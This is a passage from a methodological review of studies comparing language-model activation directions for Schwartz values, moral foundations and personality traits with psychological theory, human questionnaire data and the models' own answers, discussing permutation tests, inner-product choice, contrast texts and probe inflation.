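Judging whether the correlation between two matrices could be due to chance is harder than calculating it, because the 190 cosines come from only twenty directions. Each direction contributes to nineteen cosines, so if the direction for hedonism is badly estimated, all nineteen of its cosines are affected. Abootorabi and colleagues calculate their p-values as if they had 190 independent observations, which makes values like 10⁻¹³ far too small. With twenty values, a correlation of 0.5 would very likely still be significant in a test that accounts for this dependence, but a correlation of 0.2 is less certain to be.

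The Mantel test accounts for the dependence among cosines by shuffling whole values instead of single cosines. The researcher keeps one matrix fixed and randomly reassigns the names of the values in the other, moving each row together with its column. Every shuffled matrix has the same internal dependence as the original, but its names no longer match the values they label. The p-value is the share of shuffles that correlate with the fixed matrix at least as strongly as the original did. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) uses 10,000 shuffles to compare directions for 16 psychological traits, such as empathy and loneliness, with the correlations among people's questionnaire scores.

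*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), a study of detecting values in text, uses a related control that replaces Schwartz's order with a random order of the same nineteen values. This keeps the circular form but removes the theory's prediction of which values are adjacent. A Mantel test in effect repeats this shuffle thousands of times.

With too few values, even a perfect match can't be statistically significant. Four values can be arranged around a circle in only three different ways, so a perfect match has a p-value of 1/3. Reblitz-Richardson has the same problem with six moral foundations, which can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10.

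A small p-value shows that the names of the values are related to the structure, but not which part of the structure is responsible. In eleven of the 190 pairs, both values are finer versions of the same basic value, such as the two kinds of benevolence. Repeating the test without these pairs would show whether the match extends beyond near-synonyms.

### Procrustes alignment and two-dimensional plots

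Procrustes analysis, which Rozen and colleagues used to fit models' maps to the human one, compares the positions of points instead of the similarities of pairs. The distances that remain after the fit show which values are out of place, while a matrix correlation gives only one number for the whole structure. Even unrelated maps match to some extent, because the method can shift, rotate, reflect and often rescale a map to improve the fit. Researchers should therefore compare their result with the fits they get after shuffling the values' names.

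The method often starts from a two-dimensional map, which can leave out a lot. Han and colleagues apply principal component analysis to ten directions, one for each of Schwartz's values, and compare the map with the theoretical circle. The first two components contain 72.5 percent of the variance, compared with 22 percent for ten unrelated directions of equal length, so these ten lie fairly close to a plane. But the map still omits more than a quarter of the variance, and very different directions can appear at the same point. For example, (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2) have a cosine of −0.6 but would coincide in a plot of their first two coordinates.

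Abootorabi and colleagues include a t-SNE plot, which is even less suited to showing opposition. The t-SNE method is designed to keep close neighbors together but does not preserve long distances. The plot can therefore show clusters of related values, but two clusters on opposite sides of it are not necessarily opposed in the activations.

### The contrast text

A value direction depends on both the texts that express the value and the texts they are contrasted with. Reblitz-Richardson shows this with six concepts unrelated to morality, including tense, sentiment and grammaticality. The average cosine between the six probe directions was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, and 0.53 when all six shared one pool of 40 neutral statements.

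A simple calculation gives almost the same number for differences in means. If all concepts share one pool of neutral texts, each direction is the average for one concept minus the same neutral average. If these averages were all unrelated and equally long, every pair of directions would have a cosine of 0.5. Centering would then remove the neutral average, because it is the same in every direction. If each concept has its own neutral texts, differences between those texts remain after centering.

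This applies to the twenty values that Abootorabi and colleagues study. A language model wrote most of their neutral answers by following one of six strategies, such as questioning whether a policy is practical, pointing to its side effects or disputing the premise based on the value. Many "neutral" answers therefore dispute a claim that the other answer supports, so the directions probably contain some of the difference between supporting and disputing a claim. Centering removes this difference only if it is equally strong for all twenty values.

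Using the opposing value as the contrast would make the test circular. The benevolence direction would be the benevolence average minus the achievement average, and the achievement direction would be the reverse, so their cosine would be −1 whatever the model represents.

Hsu and colleagues instead contrast high and low levels of the same trait. They put 114 questionnaire items and answers in the prompt. They set the answers for one trait all to the maximum or all to the minimum, and choose the rest at random. The model then answers open-ended questions about everyday subjects, such as weekends and friendships. Both conditions use the same items, so the items' wording can't cause the difference between them. But this method finds directions for playing a person with a given trait, which may differ from directions for text that expresses the trait.

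### Layer and token position

For each model, Hsu and colleagues chose the layer that best matched the human data, which inflates the score. For the 14-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen 2.5, the correlation was 0.66 at the chosen layer but only 0.51 at the layer closest to 60 percent of the model's depth. For the 7-billion version, it fell from 0.42 to 0.29. The average change across 14 models was only 0.035, partly because most of them had little structure to begin with. Abootorabi and colleagues avoid this inflation because they choose the layer without using the circle.

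Studies also differ in which tokens they read. Han and colleagues average over the model's whole response, Reblitz-Richardson over a sentence, and Hsu and colleagues over up to 128 generated tokens. In a separate analysis, Hsu and colleagues read the last token before the model answers a questionnaire item. An average over a text probably reflects much of what the text is about, while the last token before a rating is closer to the decision about the rating. The two methods could therefore give different structures to compare with questionnaire answers.

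### The choice of inner product

A cosine also depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors, and this rule depends on the coordinates. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. If we change the coordinates by adding each vector's first number to its second, the vectors become (1, 1) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71.

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector and a vector for that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that any invertible change of coordinates to the final vector leaves all the scores the same if the token vectors change to compensate. Two descriptions of the same model can therefore give different cosines.

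In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and the gender it refers to, are at right angles. A cosine of zero between two value directions would then indicate more clearly that the values can vary independently. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and of a follow-up to it, found right angles almost everywhere, even between concepts where the theory doesn't predict them. A right angle between two value directions would therefore be weak evidence that the model treats the values as unrelated.

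How serious the problem is depends on where the activations come from. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) consider the queries and keys in attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Stretching the queries and compressing the keys to match doesn't change what the model does, but it can change the cosine between two queries, so that cosine is not really a property of the model. The same change leaves the residual stream untouched, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there. Using ordinary cosines is still an assumption, and repeating a comparison with a second inner product would show how much the result depends on it.

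Yao and colleagues also note that probe weights and differences in means respond differently to a change of coordinates. If the first number in every activation doubles, the first number in the difference in means doubles too, but a probe's first weight must halve to give the same output. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, the directions that the two methods gave for the same moral foundation had cosines of only about 0.7 with each other. At the first layer, the average cosine between the directions for different foundations was 0.41 with differences in means and 0.22 with probes.

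### Opposed values in similar contexts

Language models learn by predicting text, and they tend to develop similar activations for words that appear in similar contexts, as the names of opposed values often do. Obedience and independence may come up in the same paragraph of an essay on raising children, and wealth and equality in the same argument about taxes. The activations for obedience could therefore be closer to those for independence than to those for wealth, even though the twenty-value circle places conformity: rules directly opposite self-direction: action and only a quarter of the way round from power: resources.

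This effect can be strong even when the similarities still correlate well with the circle. Suppose the similarity of two values *k* steps apart is the sum of the predicted *cos(k × 18°)* and an equally strong topic effect, *cos(2k × 18°)*, which is high for both neighbors and opposites and lowest for values five steps (a quarter of the circle) apart. Opposites would then look more alike than values five steps apart, but the matrix would still have a Pearson correlation of 0.66 with the theory's predictions.

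The best way to control for similar wording is to contrast texts that discuss the same topic but take different positions. Another way is to measure how similar the wording is and remove its effect statistically. Hsu and colleagues did this with a third matrix containing the similarity of the questionnaire items for each pair of traits. The average match between the activations and the human data fell only from 0.115 to 0.113. Similar wording therefore explains little of the match, but the models could still have learned from other texts which traits people tend to mention together.

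### Theory, human data and the model's own answers

If the reference structure is a theory, a match shows that the model's activations organize value-laden texts roughly as psychologists expect. A mismatch is harder to interpret because, as Abootorabi and colleagues acknowledge, even people's answers fit the theory's circle only approximately. The labels can also contribute to a match, because annotators could assign several values to one argument. Related values may therefore share some arguments, which makes their directions more similar.

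Human data reflect how people depart from the theory, but they come from particular people. Hsu and colleagues use the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to questionnaires in Traditional Chinese. They resampled the students 2,000 times, and the resulting matrices correlated with the original at 0.97, so chance variation within this sample is a small problem. They also compared two random halves of the sample, which shows how much agreement to expect between two groups of people. If a model matches such data, the structure in its activations resembles the differences among those people.

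Only a comparison with the model's own answers tests the questionnaire directly. This comparison is more convincing if the directions come from ordinary text, because directions taken from the questionnaire items could match the answers only through their shared wording.

Comparing answers and activations separately with the Schwartz circle can't replace comparing them with each other. If a model's activations correlate with the circle at 0.5 and its answers at 0.9, the correlation between the activations and the answers could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83.

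## Whether directions for moral foundations form the predicted groups

Besides Schwartz's circle, researchers can compare activations with Moral Foundations Theory. It predicts only two groups, one with care and fairness and the other with loyalty, authority and sanctity. Three studies have looked for these groups in open models. Two did not find them, and the third found a small difference in the predicted direction. All three compare activations with the theory rather than with the models' own answers, so none directly tests a moral questionnaire.

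### Vignettes and Reddit posts

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruct version. They started from a published set of vignettes, one-sentence scenes in which someone violates a moral foundation or a social convention. A language model expanded each category to about 200 scenes, which human experts reviewed. The direction for a foundation is the difference between the model's mean last-token activations on that foundation's vignettes and on the social-convention ones. Both sets describe someone breaking a norm, so this contrast is stricter than one with neutral text.

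Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled with moral foundations, keeping only posts with a single, confident label. A post's score is the dot product of its activation with a direction of length 1. They compared the scores of posts about a foundation with those of a baseline, which they describe in some places as non-moral posts and in others as posts about social norms. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution, and divided it by the standard deviation within the groups.

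All 35 distances, one for each pairing of seven base models with five foundations, showed significant separation, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate from the baseline (median 0.39) and loyalty the hardest (0.24). The scores still overlap a lot. If both groups' scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a random post about the foundation would outscore a random baseline post about 55 percent of the time at a distance of 0.16, and about 69 percent of the time at 0.71.

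These distances also look somewhat better than they would across all layers, because they come from the best layer for each model and foundation, and only from layers where posts about the foundation scored higher than the baseline. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, these posts scored lower than the baseline in a third of the layers on average, compared with 4 percent in the instruct version.

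Yu and colleagues argue that the separation supports the theory's claim that morality has several distinct parts, against the view that it all comes down to harm. But a model with a single direction for general moral content could produce the same result. Posts about all five foundations would score above the baseline on that direction, so the five foundation directions would all pass the test even if they were identical. Steering with the directions also shifts the models' scores on a moral questionnaire, but evidence for distinct foundations has to come from comparing the foundations with each other.

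### Fairness beside authority

Yu and colleagues make this comparison in an appendix. For each pair of foundations, they measure the distance between the two sets of Reddit posts, again at the best layer. Measured this way, the foundations do not fall into the theory's two groups.

The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. Loyalty and authority were close in all 14 models, with distances from 0.06 to 0.27, but this is the only main pattern that fits the theory. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 models. In the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the distance from authority was 0.82 for sanctity and 0.07 for loyalty. In most models, therefore, fairness, loyalty and authority are close together, while care and sanctity are each separate.

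The results from the fourteen models are not fully independent. Each instruct model shares its original training with a base model, and all fourteen were given the same vignettes and posts, so a quirk in those texts could affect every result. Both exceptions for fairness are versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

A small distance can also mean that a direction from the vignettes doesn't work well on Reddit posts. On an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the loyalty vignettes are the most positive (0.21 on average) and the authority vignettes the most negative (−0.19), so a direction that separates the two may partly reflect tone. If the Reddit posts about loyalty and authority don't differ in tone in the same way, their scores could overlap even in a model that distinguishes the two foundations. Training a probe on the posts would help show whether this explains the small distance.

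Yu and colleagues suggest that the directions for fairness, loyalty and authority are close because pretraining and later training both reward compliance. Instruction training can't be the main cause, since loyalty and authority are also close in all seven base models, and fairness is closer to authority than to care in six of them. A simpler possibility is that the texts have similar subjects, since violations of fairness include fraud and cheating, which usually break a rule that some authority has set.

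The directions may still match how people's moral foundations relate to each other, even where they don't match the theory. Yu and colleagues cite cross-cultural research in which these relations vary considerably between societies, and in some non-Western samples fairness does not consistently go with care.

### Probes with matched neutral sentences

Reblitz-Richardson measured cosines between probe directions in three base models from the OLMo family: one with 1.5 billion parameters, one with 7.3 billion, and one with 6.9 billion that activates only some of them for each token. The study adds liberty as a sixth foundation and counts it as individualizing. Each foundation has 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training the probe and 8 for testing it. Each pair has a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

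The probes distinguished the moral sentences from their twins with nearly perfect accuracy, though each foundation had only 16 test sentences. As with the Reddit posts, this accuracy does not show whether the foundations differ from each other. If all six probes had learned one general moral direction, the cosines between them would be close to 1.

The average in the smaller OLMo-2 model was 0.26 at layer 7, and it stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 from layer 6 onward. If all the cosines were equal, each direction of length 1 would be the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

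*direction = √0.26 × shared part + √0.74 × own part*

The shared part would account for 26 percent of the direction's squared length. The foundations are therefore mostly distinct but have something in common.

Reblitz-Richardson compared the moral directions with the six non-moral ones to test whether the shared part comes from contrasting marked text with neutral text. With matched neutral sentences, the non-moral directions had an average cosine of 0.013, and the average for the moral directions was 0.22 higher (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.24, from resampling the sentence pairs). Using a common pool of neutral statements raised the non-moral average to 0.53, but such a pool can't be the source of the moral directions' shared part, because each moral sentence also had its own matched neutral sentence.

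The shared part also seems mostly learned. With the model's initial random weights, the average cosine between the moral directions was 0.06. It rose to 0.34 within the first 5,000 training steps and then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

The non-moral control is weaker than it looks. Its concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have little to do with one another, so we would expect their directions to have cosines near zero. The moral foundations all belong to one subject, and six related concepts from another subject might also have an average cosine well above zero.

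Emotion is the most obvious alternative explanation for the similarity between the moral directions. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal tend to be emotionally charged, while their neutral counterparts are calm. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study did not control for this. One could pair emotional but morally neutral sentences, for instance about grief or a narrow escape, with calm counterparts. If the directions from these pairs were as similar to the moral directions as those are to each other, the shared part would probably represent emotion.

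### A test with only ten possible splits

To test the theory's groups, Reblitz-Richardson subtracts the average cosine between foundations in different groups from the average within groups. At layer 7 the two averages are 0.265 and 0.260, a difference of only 0.005. The test then calculates the same difference for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are twenty ways to choose three foundations out of six, but choosing care, fairness and liberty gives the same split as choosing the other three, so only ten splits are different:

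*number of splits = 20 / 2 = 10*

The p-value can't fall below 0.10 because the predicted split is itself one of the ten. Even two perfectly separated groups would therefore not reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight foundations in two groups of four would allow 35 splits and a smallest p-value of 0.03.

In the smaller OLMo-2 model, the predicted split ranked no better than fourth out of ten at any layer, and p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. In the larger model, they ranged from 0.30 to 0.90. These results don't support the predicted groups, but they can't rule out a small effect.

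Another analysis in the same study had enough labels for a permutation test. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of moral dilemma, one for each pair of foundations in conflict. Pairs of directions whose dilemmas shared a foundation had an average cosine of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for pairs that didn't (p = 0.0001). The activations therefore reflect which foundations a text involves, even though the foundations don't form the predicted groups.

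Much of the group result depends on liberty. At layer 7, liberty has a cosine of 0.32 with both loyalty and authority, but only 0.22 with care and 0.24 with fairness. Texts about liberty are often about resisting authority, so this may be another case of opposed values appearing in similar contexts. Removing liberty leaves the five foundations that Yu and colleagues studied, which can also be split in ten ways, into a pair and a group of three. The table shows the within-group minus between-group difference for the two best splits, calculated from Reblitz-Richardson's published cosines for three layers of the smaller model.

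| Layer | Care and fairness; loyalty, authority and sanctity (predicted) | Care and sanctity; fairness, loyalty and authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.069 | 0.093 |

The predicted split now ranks first or second at each of these layers. Dropping a foundation after seeing the results is not a fair test, and even a rank of first would give a p-value of 0.10. But the comparison shows that the near-zero difference at layer 7 comes largely from where the theory places liberty.

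The directions aren't precise enough to choose between the two splits in the table. Resampling the 32 training pairs typically turned a direction by about 37 degrees in the later layers, and by more at layer 0. Under resampling, the average of all fifteen cosines at layer 7 has a 95 percent interval of 0.22 to 0.25, and individual cosines are less certain. In the larger OLMo-2 model, only 110 of the 192 combinations of foundation and layer reached the study's stability threshold, a cosine of 0.8 with the original direction.

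### The care and sanctity pairing

Reblitz-Richardson also used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar directions or clusters. The resulting clusters did not match the theory's groups at any layer. The most consistent result was the pairing of care and sanctity, which were in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers. This pairing also appeared in the model that activates only some of its parameters. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both foundations are about protection, since care concerns protecting people from harm and sanctity concerns protecting sacred things from degradation.

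The published cosine similarities give little support to this explanation. Care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair at all three layers (0.20 against 0.22 at layer 0, 0.23 against 0.26 at layer 7, and 0.20 against 0.26 at layer 15). Sanctity is closest to authority at all three layers, and care is closest to fairness at layers 7 and 15. Clustering must eventually place every foundation in a group, so once loyalty, authority and liberty have merged, care and sanctity could end up together mainly because neither is close to that cluster.

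This would fit the distances Yu and colleagues found, where care and sanctity are both far from the other foundations and usually from each other. The cosines at the other 13 layers would show whether the care and sanctity directions are ever close enough for a shared theme of protection to be a plausible explanation.

An analysis without labels also gives little support to the theory's categories. Reblitz-Richardson used algorithms to cluster the larger OLMo-2 model's activations for moral sentences. The clusters' best agreement with the foundations was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model contains enough information to separate the foundations, but the differences between them account for little of the main variation in its activations.

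### The family-separation score

Abootorabi and colleagues added a smaller check with moral foundations. They took posts from the same Reddit collection as Yu and colleagues, kept those whose label at least three annotators fully agreed on, and turned them into questions with contrasting answers, 200 for each foundation. They used the revised theory, with care and equality in one group and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in the other.

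Their score is also the average cosine within groups minus the average between groups. They compared methods that calculate a direction from differences in activations with methods that optimize a vector until the model is more likely to give the desired answers than others.

| Method | Type | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified activations | Baseline | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Difference in means (CAA) | Activation differences | 0.097 | 0.104 |
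| Sparse autoencoder (SAS) | Activation differences | 0.089 | 0.092 |
| SphericalSteer | Activation differences | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| ODESteer | Activation differences | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| OPT | Optimized for answers | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| BiPO | Optimized for answers | −0.029 | 0.023 |
| COLD-Steer | Optimized for answers | −0.006 | −0.028 |

Every method based on activation differences does better than the optimized ones, though on Llama the gap between ODESteer and OPT is only 0.01. Abootorabi and colleagues don't give p-values for these scores. Six foundations can be divided into a pair and a group of four in 15 ways, so a test that shuffled the foundations' names could not give a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.067.

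The score also depends mostly on the binding foundations. Of the seven pairs within groups, six are binding pairs and only one is care with equality. Suppose proportionality, loyalty and authority have cosines of 0.23 with one another, and every other pair of foundations has a cosine of zero. The average between groups would be zero, and the score would be

*(3 × 0.23 + 4 × 0) / 7 ≈ 0.10*

This matches the best results in the table, although in the example care and equality are unrelated and purity stands alone. Yu and colleagues found essentially the same arrangement, but with fairness as a single foundation. They count the closeness of fairness to authority as evidence against the theory's groups, but the same closeness can support those groups once fairness is divided and proportionality counts as binding. A positive score therefore doesn't show that both predicted groups exist.

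### Sources of the disagreement

| | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson | Abootorabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 base and instruct models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Three base models from one family, 1.5 to 7.3 billion parameters | Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Texts | Vignettes for the directions, Reddit posts for the test | Short sentences | Questions and answers based on Reddit posts |
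| Contrast | Social conventions, or another foundation | A neutral twin for each sentence | A contrasting answer to the same question |
| Individualizing foundations | Care, fairness | Care, fairness, liberty | Care, equality |
| Measure | Distance between the scores of labeled posts | Cosines between probe directions | Cosines between steering directions |
| Predicted groups | Not reproduced | No evidence, in a test that could not reach significance | Weak positive separation, no significance test |

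The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yu and colleagues mainly claim that models separate each foundation from a baseline, and Reblitz-Richardson's probes also separate them. The relations between foundations are partly similar too. Of the five foundations in both studies, loyalty and authority are the closest pair at all three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson published cosines. Fairness is closer to authority than to care at each of these layers. At layer 7, for example, its cosine is 0.29 with authority and 0.26 with care.

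Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how each study assigns foundations to groups. Counting liberty as individualizing lowers the separation that Reblitz-Richardson measured, and counting proportionality as binding may raise the score that Abootorabi and colleagues report.

The directions also depend on the texts used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis with 30 of the original vignettes that Yu and colleagues expanded, five per foundation. The vignette and sentence-pair directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations from the same set of texts had average cosines of about 0.4 or higher. Five vignettes give a noisy direction, and a shared neutral baseline probably raised the cosines within the vignette set. Even so, changing the texts altered a direction more than changing the foundation did, so two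 studies could get different groups from the same model.

Findings conflict on where sanctity sits relative to authority. The two are far apart in most of the models Yu and colleagues tested, but authority is sanctity's closest neighbor in the cosines Reblitz-Richardson published. This may be because the studies contrasted sanctity texts with different kinds of text. Posts about sanctity may often concern subjects such as religion or sex, which would set them apart from posts about other foundations. Comparing each text with a neutral one on the same topic removes much of that difference. Running both contrasts on the same texts and models would test this explanation.

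In both versions of Qwen2.5-32B, the direction for fairness is closer to care than to authority, as the theory predicts. It is closer to authority in the smaller Qwen2.5 models and in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, so neither model size nor model family explains the difference.

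## Studies that measure answers and activations in the same models

No published study appears to compare a similarity matrix from a model's answers with one from the same model's value directions for a full set of values. Hsu and colleagues come closest, but their questionnaires measure personality, mood and well-being, not values.

### Studies of values that stop short of the comparison

Han and colleagues have both PVQ answers and directions for Schwartz's ten values from the same models, but they compare the directions only with Schwartz's circle. *BACH-V* (2026), a study of how models connect abstract values with concrete events, reports probes that respond more strongly to text about their own value than to text about other values, even when the text is a model's reasoning about a decision. This shows that the probes distinguish between values. Value structure would appear in how strongly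 each probe responds to text about the other values, for instance if a probe for benevolence responded more to text about universalism than to text about achievement.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible options. One set of scenarios contrasts obedience with emancipation, and the other contrasts a sacred outlook with a secular one. For open models, the study also computed a value direction for each contrast, as the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of choice. Two directions give only one cosine, so there is no structure to test. The directions may also partly reflect the order of the options. Where the two poles were identifiable, the emancipative or secular option came second in 91.5 percent of items, so a direction that separates the two kinds of choice also nearly separates "option 1" from "option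 2".

Researchers must also decide which answers to compare with the activations. *STONIC* (2026) covers 35 configurations of open models, with the 40-item PVQ, three other ways of asking about 5,144 situations, and activations recorded in the same runs. Didenko and colleagues report a median correlation of only 0.04 (n = 14) between a model's value ranking on the PVQ and its ranking in free-text responses. If two rankings correlate this weakly, a ranking read from activations could not correlate above about 0.72 with both. These figures concern which values rank highest, not which go together, but researchers could use the same data to compare structures too.

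### The cross-persona task

Earlier studies of answers had to invent personas or name a value in the prompt. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their variation from the 272 Taiwanese students, who filled in seven questionnaires on empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five personality traits, self-construal (how independent or connected to others people consider themselves), life satisfaction and loneliness. The 16 traits in the human data are the subscales of these questionnaires.

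In the cross-persona task, the prompt contains one student's answers to one questionnaire, and the model has to answer the other six as that student would. For example, the prompt might contain a student's twenty answers about loneliness and an item about life satisfaction for the model to rate. Each item gets its own prompt, and the option with the highest probability counts as the answer. Hsu and colleagues repeat this using each questionnaire in turn to supply the persona. They test seven base models and the instruct version of each, all from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

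This gives a correlation for each pair of subscales, such as the one between students' loneliness and the life satisfaction that the model predicts for them. Hsu and colleagues compare these correlations with the human ones in two ways. Alignment is the ordinary correlation between the two sets and measures whether the pattern is the same. The slope measures whether the model's correlations are stronger or weaker than the human ones:

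*model's correlation = intercept + slope × human correlation*

Suppose loneliness and life satisfaction correlate at −0.4 among the students. With an intercept of zero, a slope of 1.5 gives −0.6 (amplification) and a slope of 0.5 gives −0.2 (attenuation). Larger models had higher alignment and steeper slopes. The 14-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen had an alignment of 0.81 and a slope of 1.53, while the smallest instruct models had slopes of about 0.5.

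Some amplification results from making good predictions. If a model predicts life satisfaction from loneliness alone, using the best-fitting straight line, its predictions correlate with loneliness at −1, even though the human correlation is −0.4. This happens because equally lonely people all get the same prediction, although they differ in how satisfied they are. The effect is smaller in the real task, where the model sees separate answers and can only choose whole numbers. Still, a slope above 1 doesn't show that the model overestimates how much loneliness matters.

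Measurement error also makes human correlations look weaker than they are. Hsu and colleagues corrected for this and still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters when they compared whole questionnaires. With all 16 subscales, the amplification disappeared and the corrected slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, because some Big Five subscales have only two items and very low reliability. Low reliability makes the correction large. For example, an observed correlation of 0.20 between subscales with reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.60 becomes 0.47. Hsu and colleagues argue that such reliability estimates are untrustworthy. The amplification depends on which subscales are included, since the slopes rise above 1 again (1.22 to 1.36) with only the five most reliable.

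### Directions and probes

Hsu and colleagues read the activations in two ways. To study the geometry, they derive each direction from ordinary conversation by contrasting activations when the persona's answers on one subscale are all high with activations when they are all low. They then compare the cosines between the 16 directions with the human correlations.

The probes instead follow the cross-persona task as closely as possible. Each probe is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the student's response from the activation at the last token before the model answers an item. Both calculations average the items into subscale scores and compute correlations from them, but one uses the model's chosen option for each item and the other uses the probe's prediction.

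The table shows the results for the nine models with all three measurements. Geometry is the correlation between the cosines and the human correlations.

| Model | Geometry | Probe slope | Slope of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B Instruct | About 0 | 1.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 1B Instruct | About 0 | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3B Instruct | 0.03 | 1.38 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | About 0 | 1.63 | 0.85 |
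| Qwen 7B Instruct | 0.42 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.37 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Llama 8B Base | −0.06 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 14B Instruct | 0.66 | 1.77 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 14B Base | 0.13 | 1.70 | 1.28 |

Controlling for similar item wording barely changed the geometry on average, and changed it by less than 0.03 in every model. It lowered the alignment of the models' answers by less than 0.01 on average.

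### Structured answers without matching directions

Qwen 14B Base has a slope of 1.28 in its answers, but its directions have almost no human-like geometry (0.13). The model uses one student's answers to predict others in a structured way, though a researcher who saw only the directions might conclude that it has no structured representation of personality.

The two measurements require different abilities from a base model. It can fill in the rest of a questionnaire by continuing a pattern, which base models learn to do. To produce the directions, the model has to infer a personality from 114 answers and then write about weekends or friendships as that person would. If the model does not adopt the persona and writes ordinary text, the high and low conditions will differ very little, and the directions will be mostly noise. The low geometry could therefore result from this failure rather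 than from a lack of structure.

One could check this by extracting the directions from the activations just before the model answers an item, where a base model is clearly using the persona. If the directions still showed almost no human-like geometry there, their mismatch with the answers would be stronger evidence that the model produces structured answers without human-like directions.

Noise is a particular concern in the small models, because Hsu and colleagues found that the directions in these models were unreliable. Llama 3B Instruct has a slope of 0.85 in its answers but no measurable geometry. Poorly estimated directions would give no measurable geometry even if the underlying geometry were human-like.

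### Decodable structure that small models' answers weaken

The other mismatch is between the probes and the answers. In Llama 1B Instruct, the probes' predictions have a slope of 1.44, while the model's own answers have a slope of 0.53. Across the nine models, the probe slopes vary less (1.38 to 1.77) than the answer slopes (0.52 to 1.53). Hsu and colleagues call the gap "readout attenuation", a name that suggests small models contain a strong structure and lose much of it when they answer.

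Part of the gap comes from the probes. Suppose two traits correlate at 0.5, and the activations contain each trait plus independent noise with the same variance as the trait. The best linear predictions of the two traits then correlate at 0.69. Each trait carries some information about the other, so each prediction uses both noisy measurements. This makes the predictions more strongly correlated than the traits. With a tenth as much noise variance, the predictions correlate at 0.54.

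Hsu and colleagues measured this effect with synthetic data. They generated scores for 272 artificial students, giving the scores the same correlations as the human data. They then mixed the scores at random into artificial activations, added noise and trained the same kind of probe. Without inflation, the slope would be 1. It ranged from 1.03 to 1.11 with the least noise and from 1.39 to 1.56 with the most. The pattern of correlations matched the original almost perfectly throughout (at least 0.97), so the probes exaggerate the strength of the relationships but preserve their order.

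To correct the probe slopes for noise, Hsu and colleagues estimated the noise in each model and subtracted the slope that synthetic data with similar noise would give. The corrected slopes ranged from −0.09 in Qwen 3B Instruct to 0.66 in Qwen 14B Instruct. A corrected slope of zero means that the activations contain the human correlations without amplifying them. The corrected slopes are only rough, because the noise estimates come from a separate analysis of the directions' reliability. They still correlate with the slopes of the models' answers (r = 0.88) nearly as strongly as the uncorrected slopes do (r = 0.91).

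Rounding may account for most of the rest. A probe can predict 2.8 for one student and 3.3 for another, but a model has to answer with a whole number. Rounding the probes' predictions reduced their average slope from 1.60 to 0.71, which is below the average slope of the models' answers (1.01). The rounded predictions and the answers have about the same slope in the small models, but in Qwen 14B Instruct the answers have a much steeper slope (1.53 against 0.97). Taking a probability-weighted average of the options instead of the most likely one would remove the rounding from the models' answers. Hsu and colleagues tried this only on Qwen 14B Instruct, where it made little difference, so it is untested where the gap is largest.

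A more basic problem is that the probes are trained on the students' real answers. The prompt already contains the persona's answers, and the activations may carry them forward to the last token. A probe could then learn from the students' data that lonely students tend to be less satisfied with life, even if the model does not represent that link. In a separate test with 243 invented Big Five profiles, probes recovered the levels given in the prompt almost perfectly from Qwen 14B Instruct's activations (r = 0.996). Copying would also fit the small variation in probe slopes, because even a weak model can carry information forward.

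Shuffling the activations among students cut the probe slope in Llama 8B Instruct from 1.70 to 0.25. The probes therefore depend on information about the particular student, but the persona's answers already provide such information. Training the same probes on those answers, without a language model, would show how much structure the model adds.

### Comparing each model's two structures with each other

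Across the 14 variants, models with more human-like geometry also amplify the human correlations more (r = 0.68, p = 0.008). Controlling for model size leaves this correlation almost unchanged at 0.69, so size doesn't explain it. The correlation is 0.90 among the seven instruct models and 0.17 among the seven base models, but this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.064). The variants also come from only two families, so they aren't independent.

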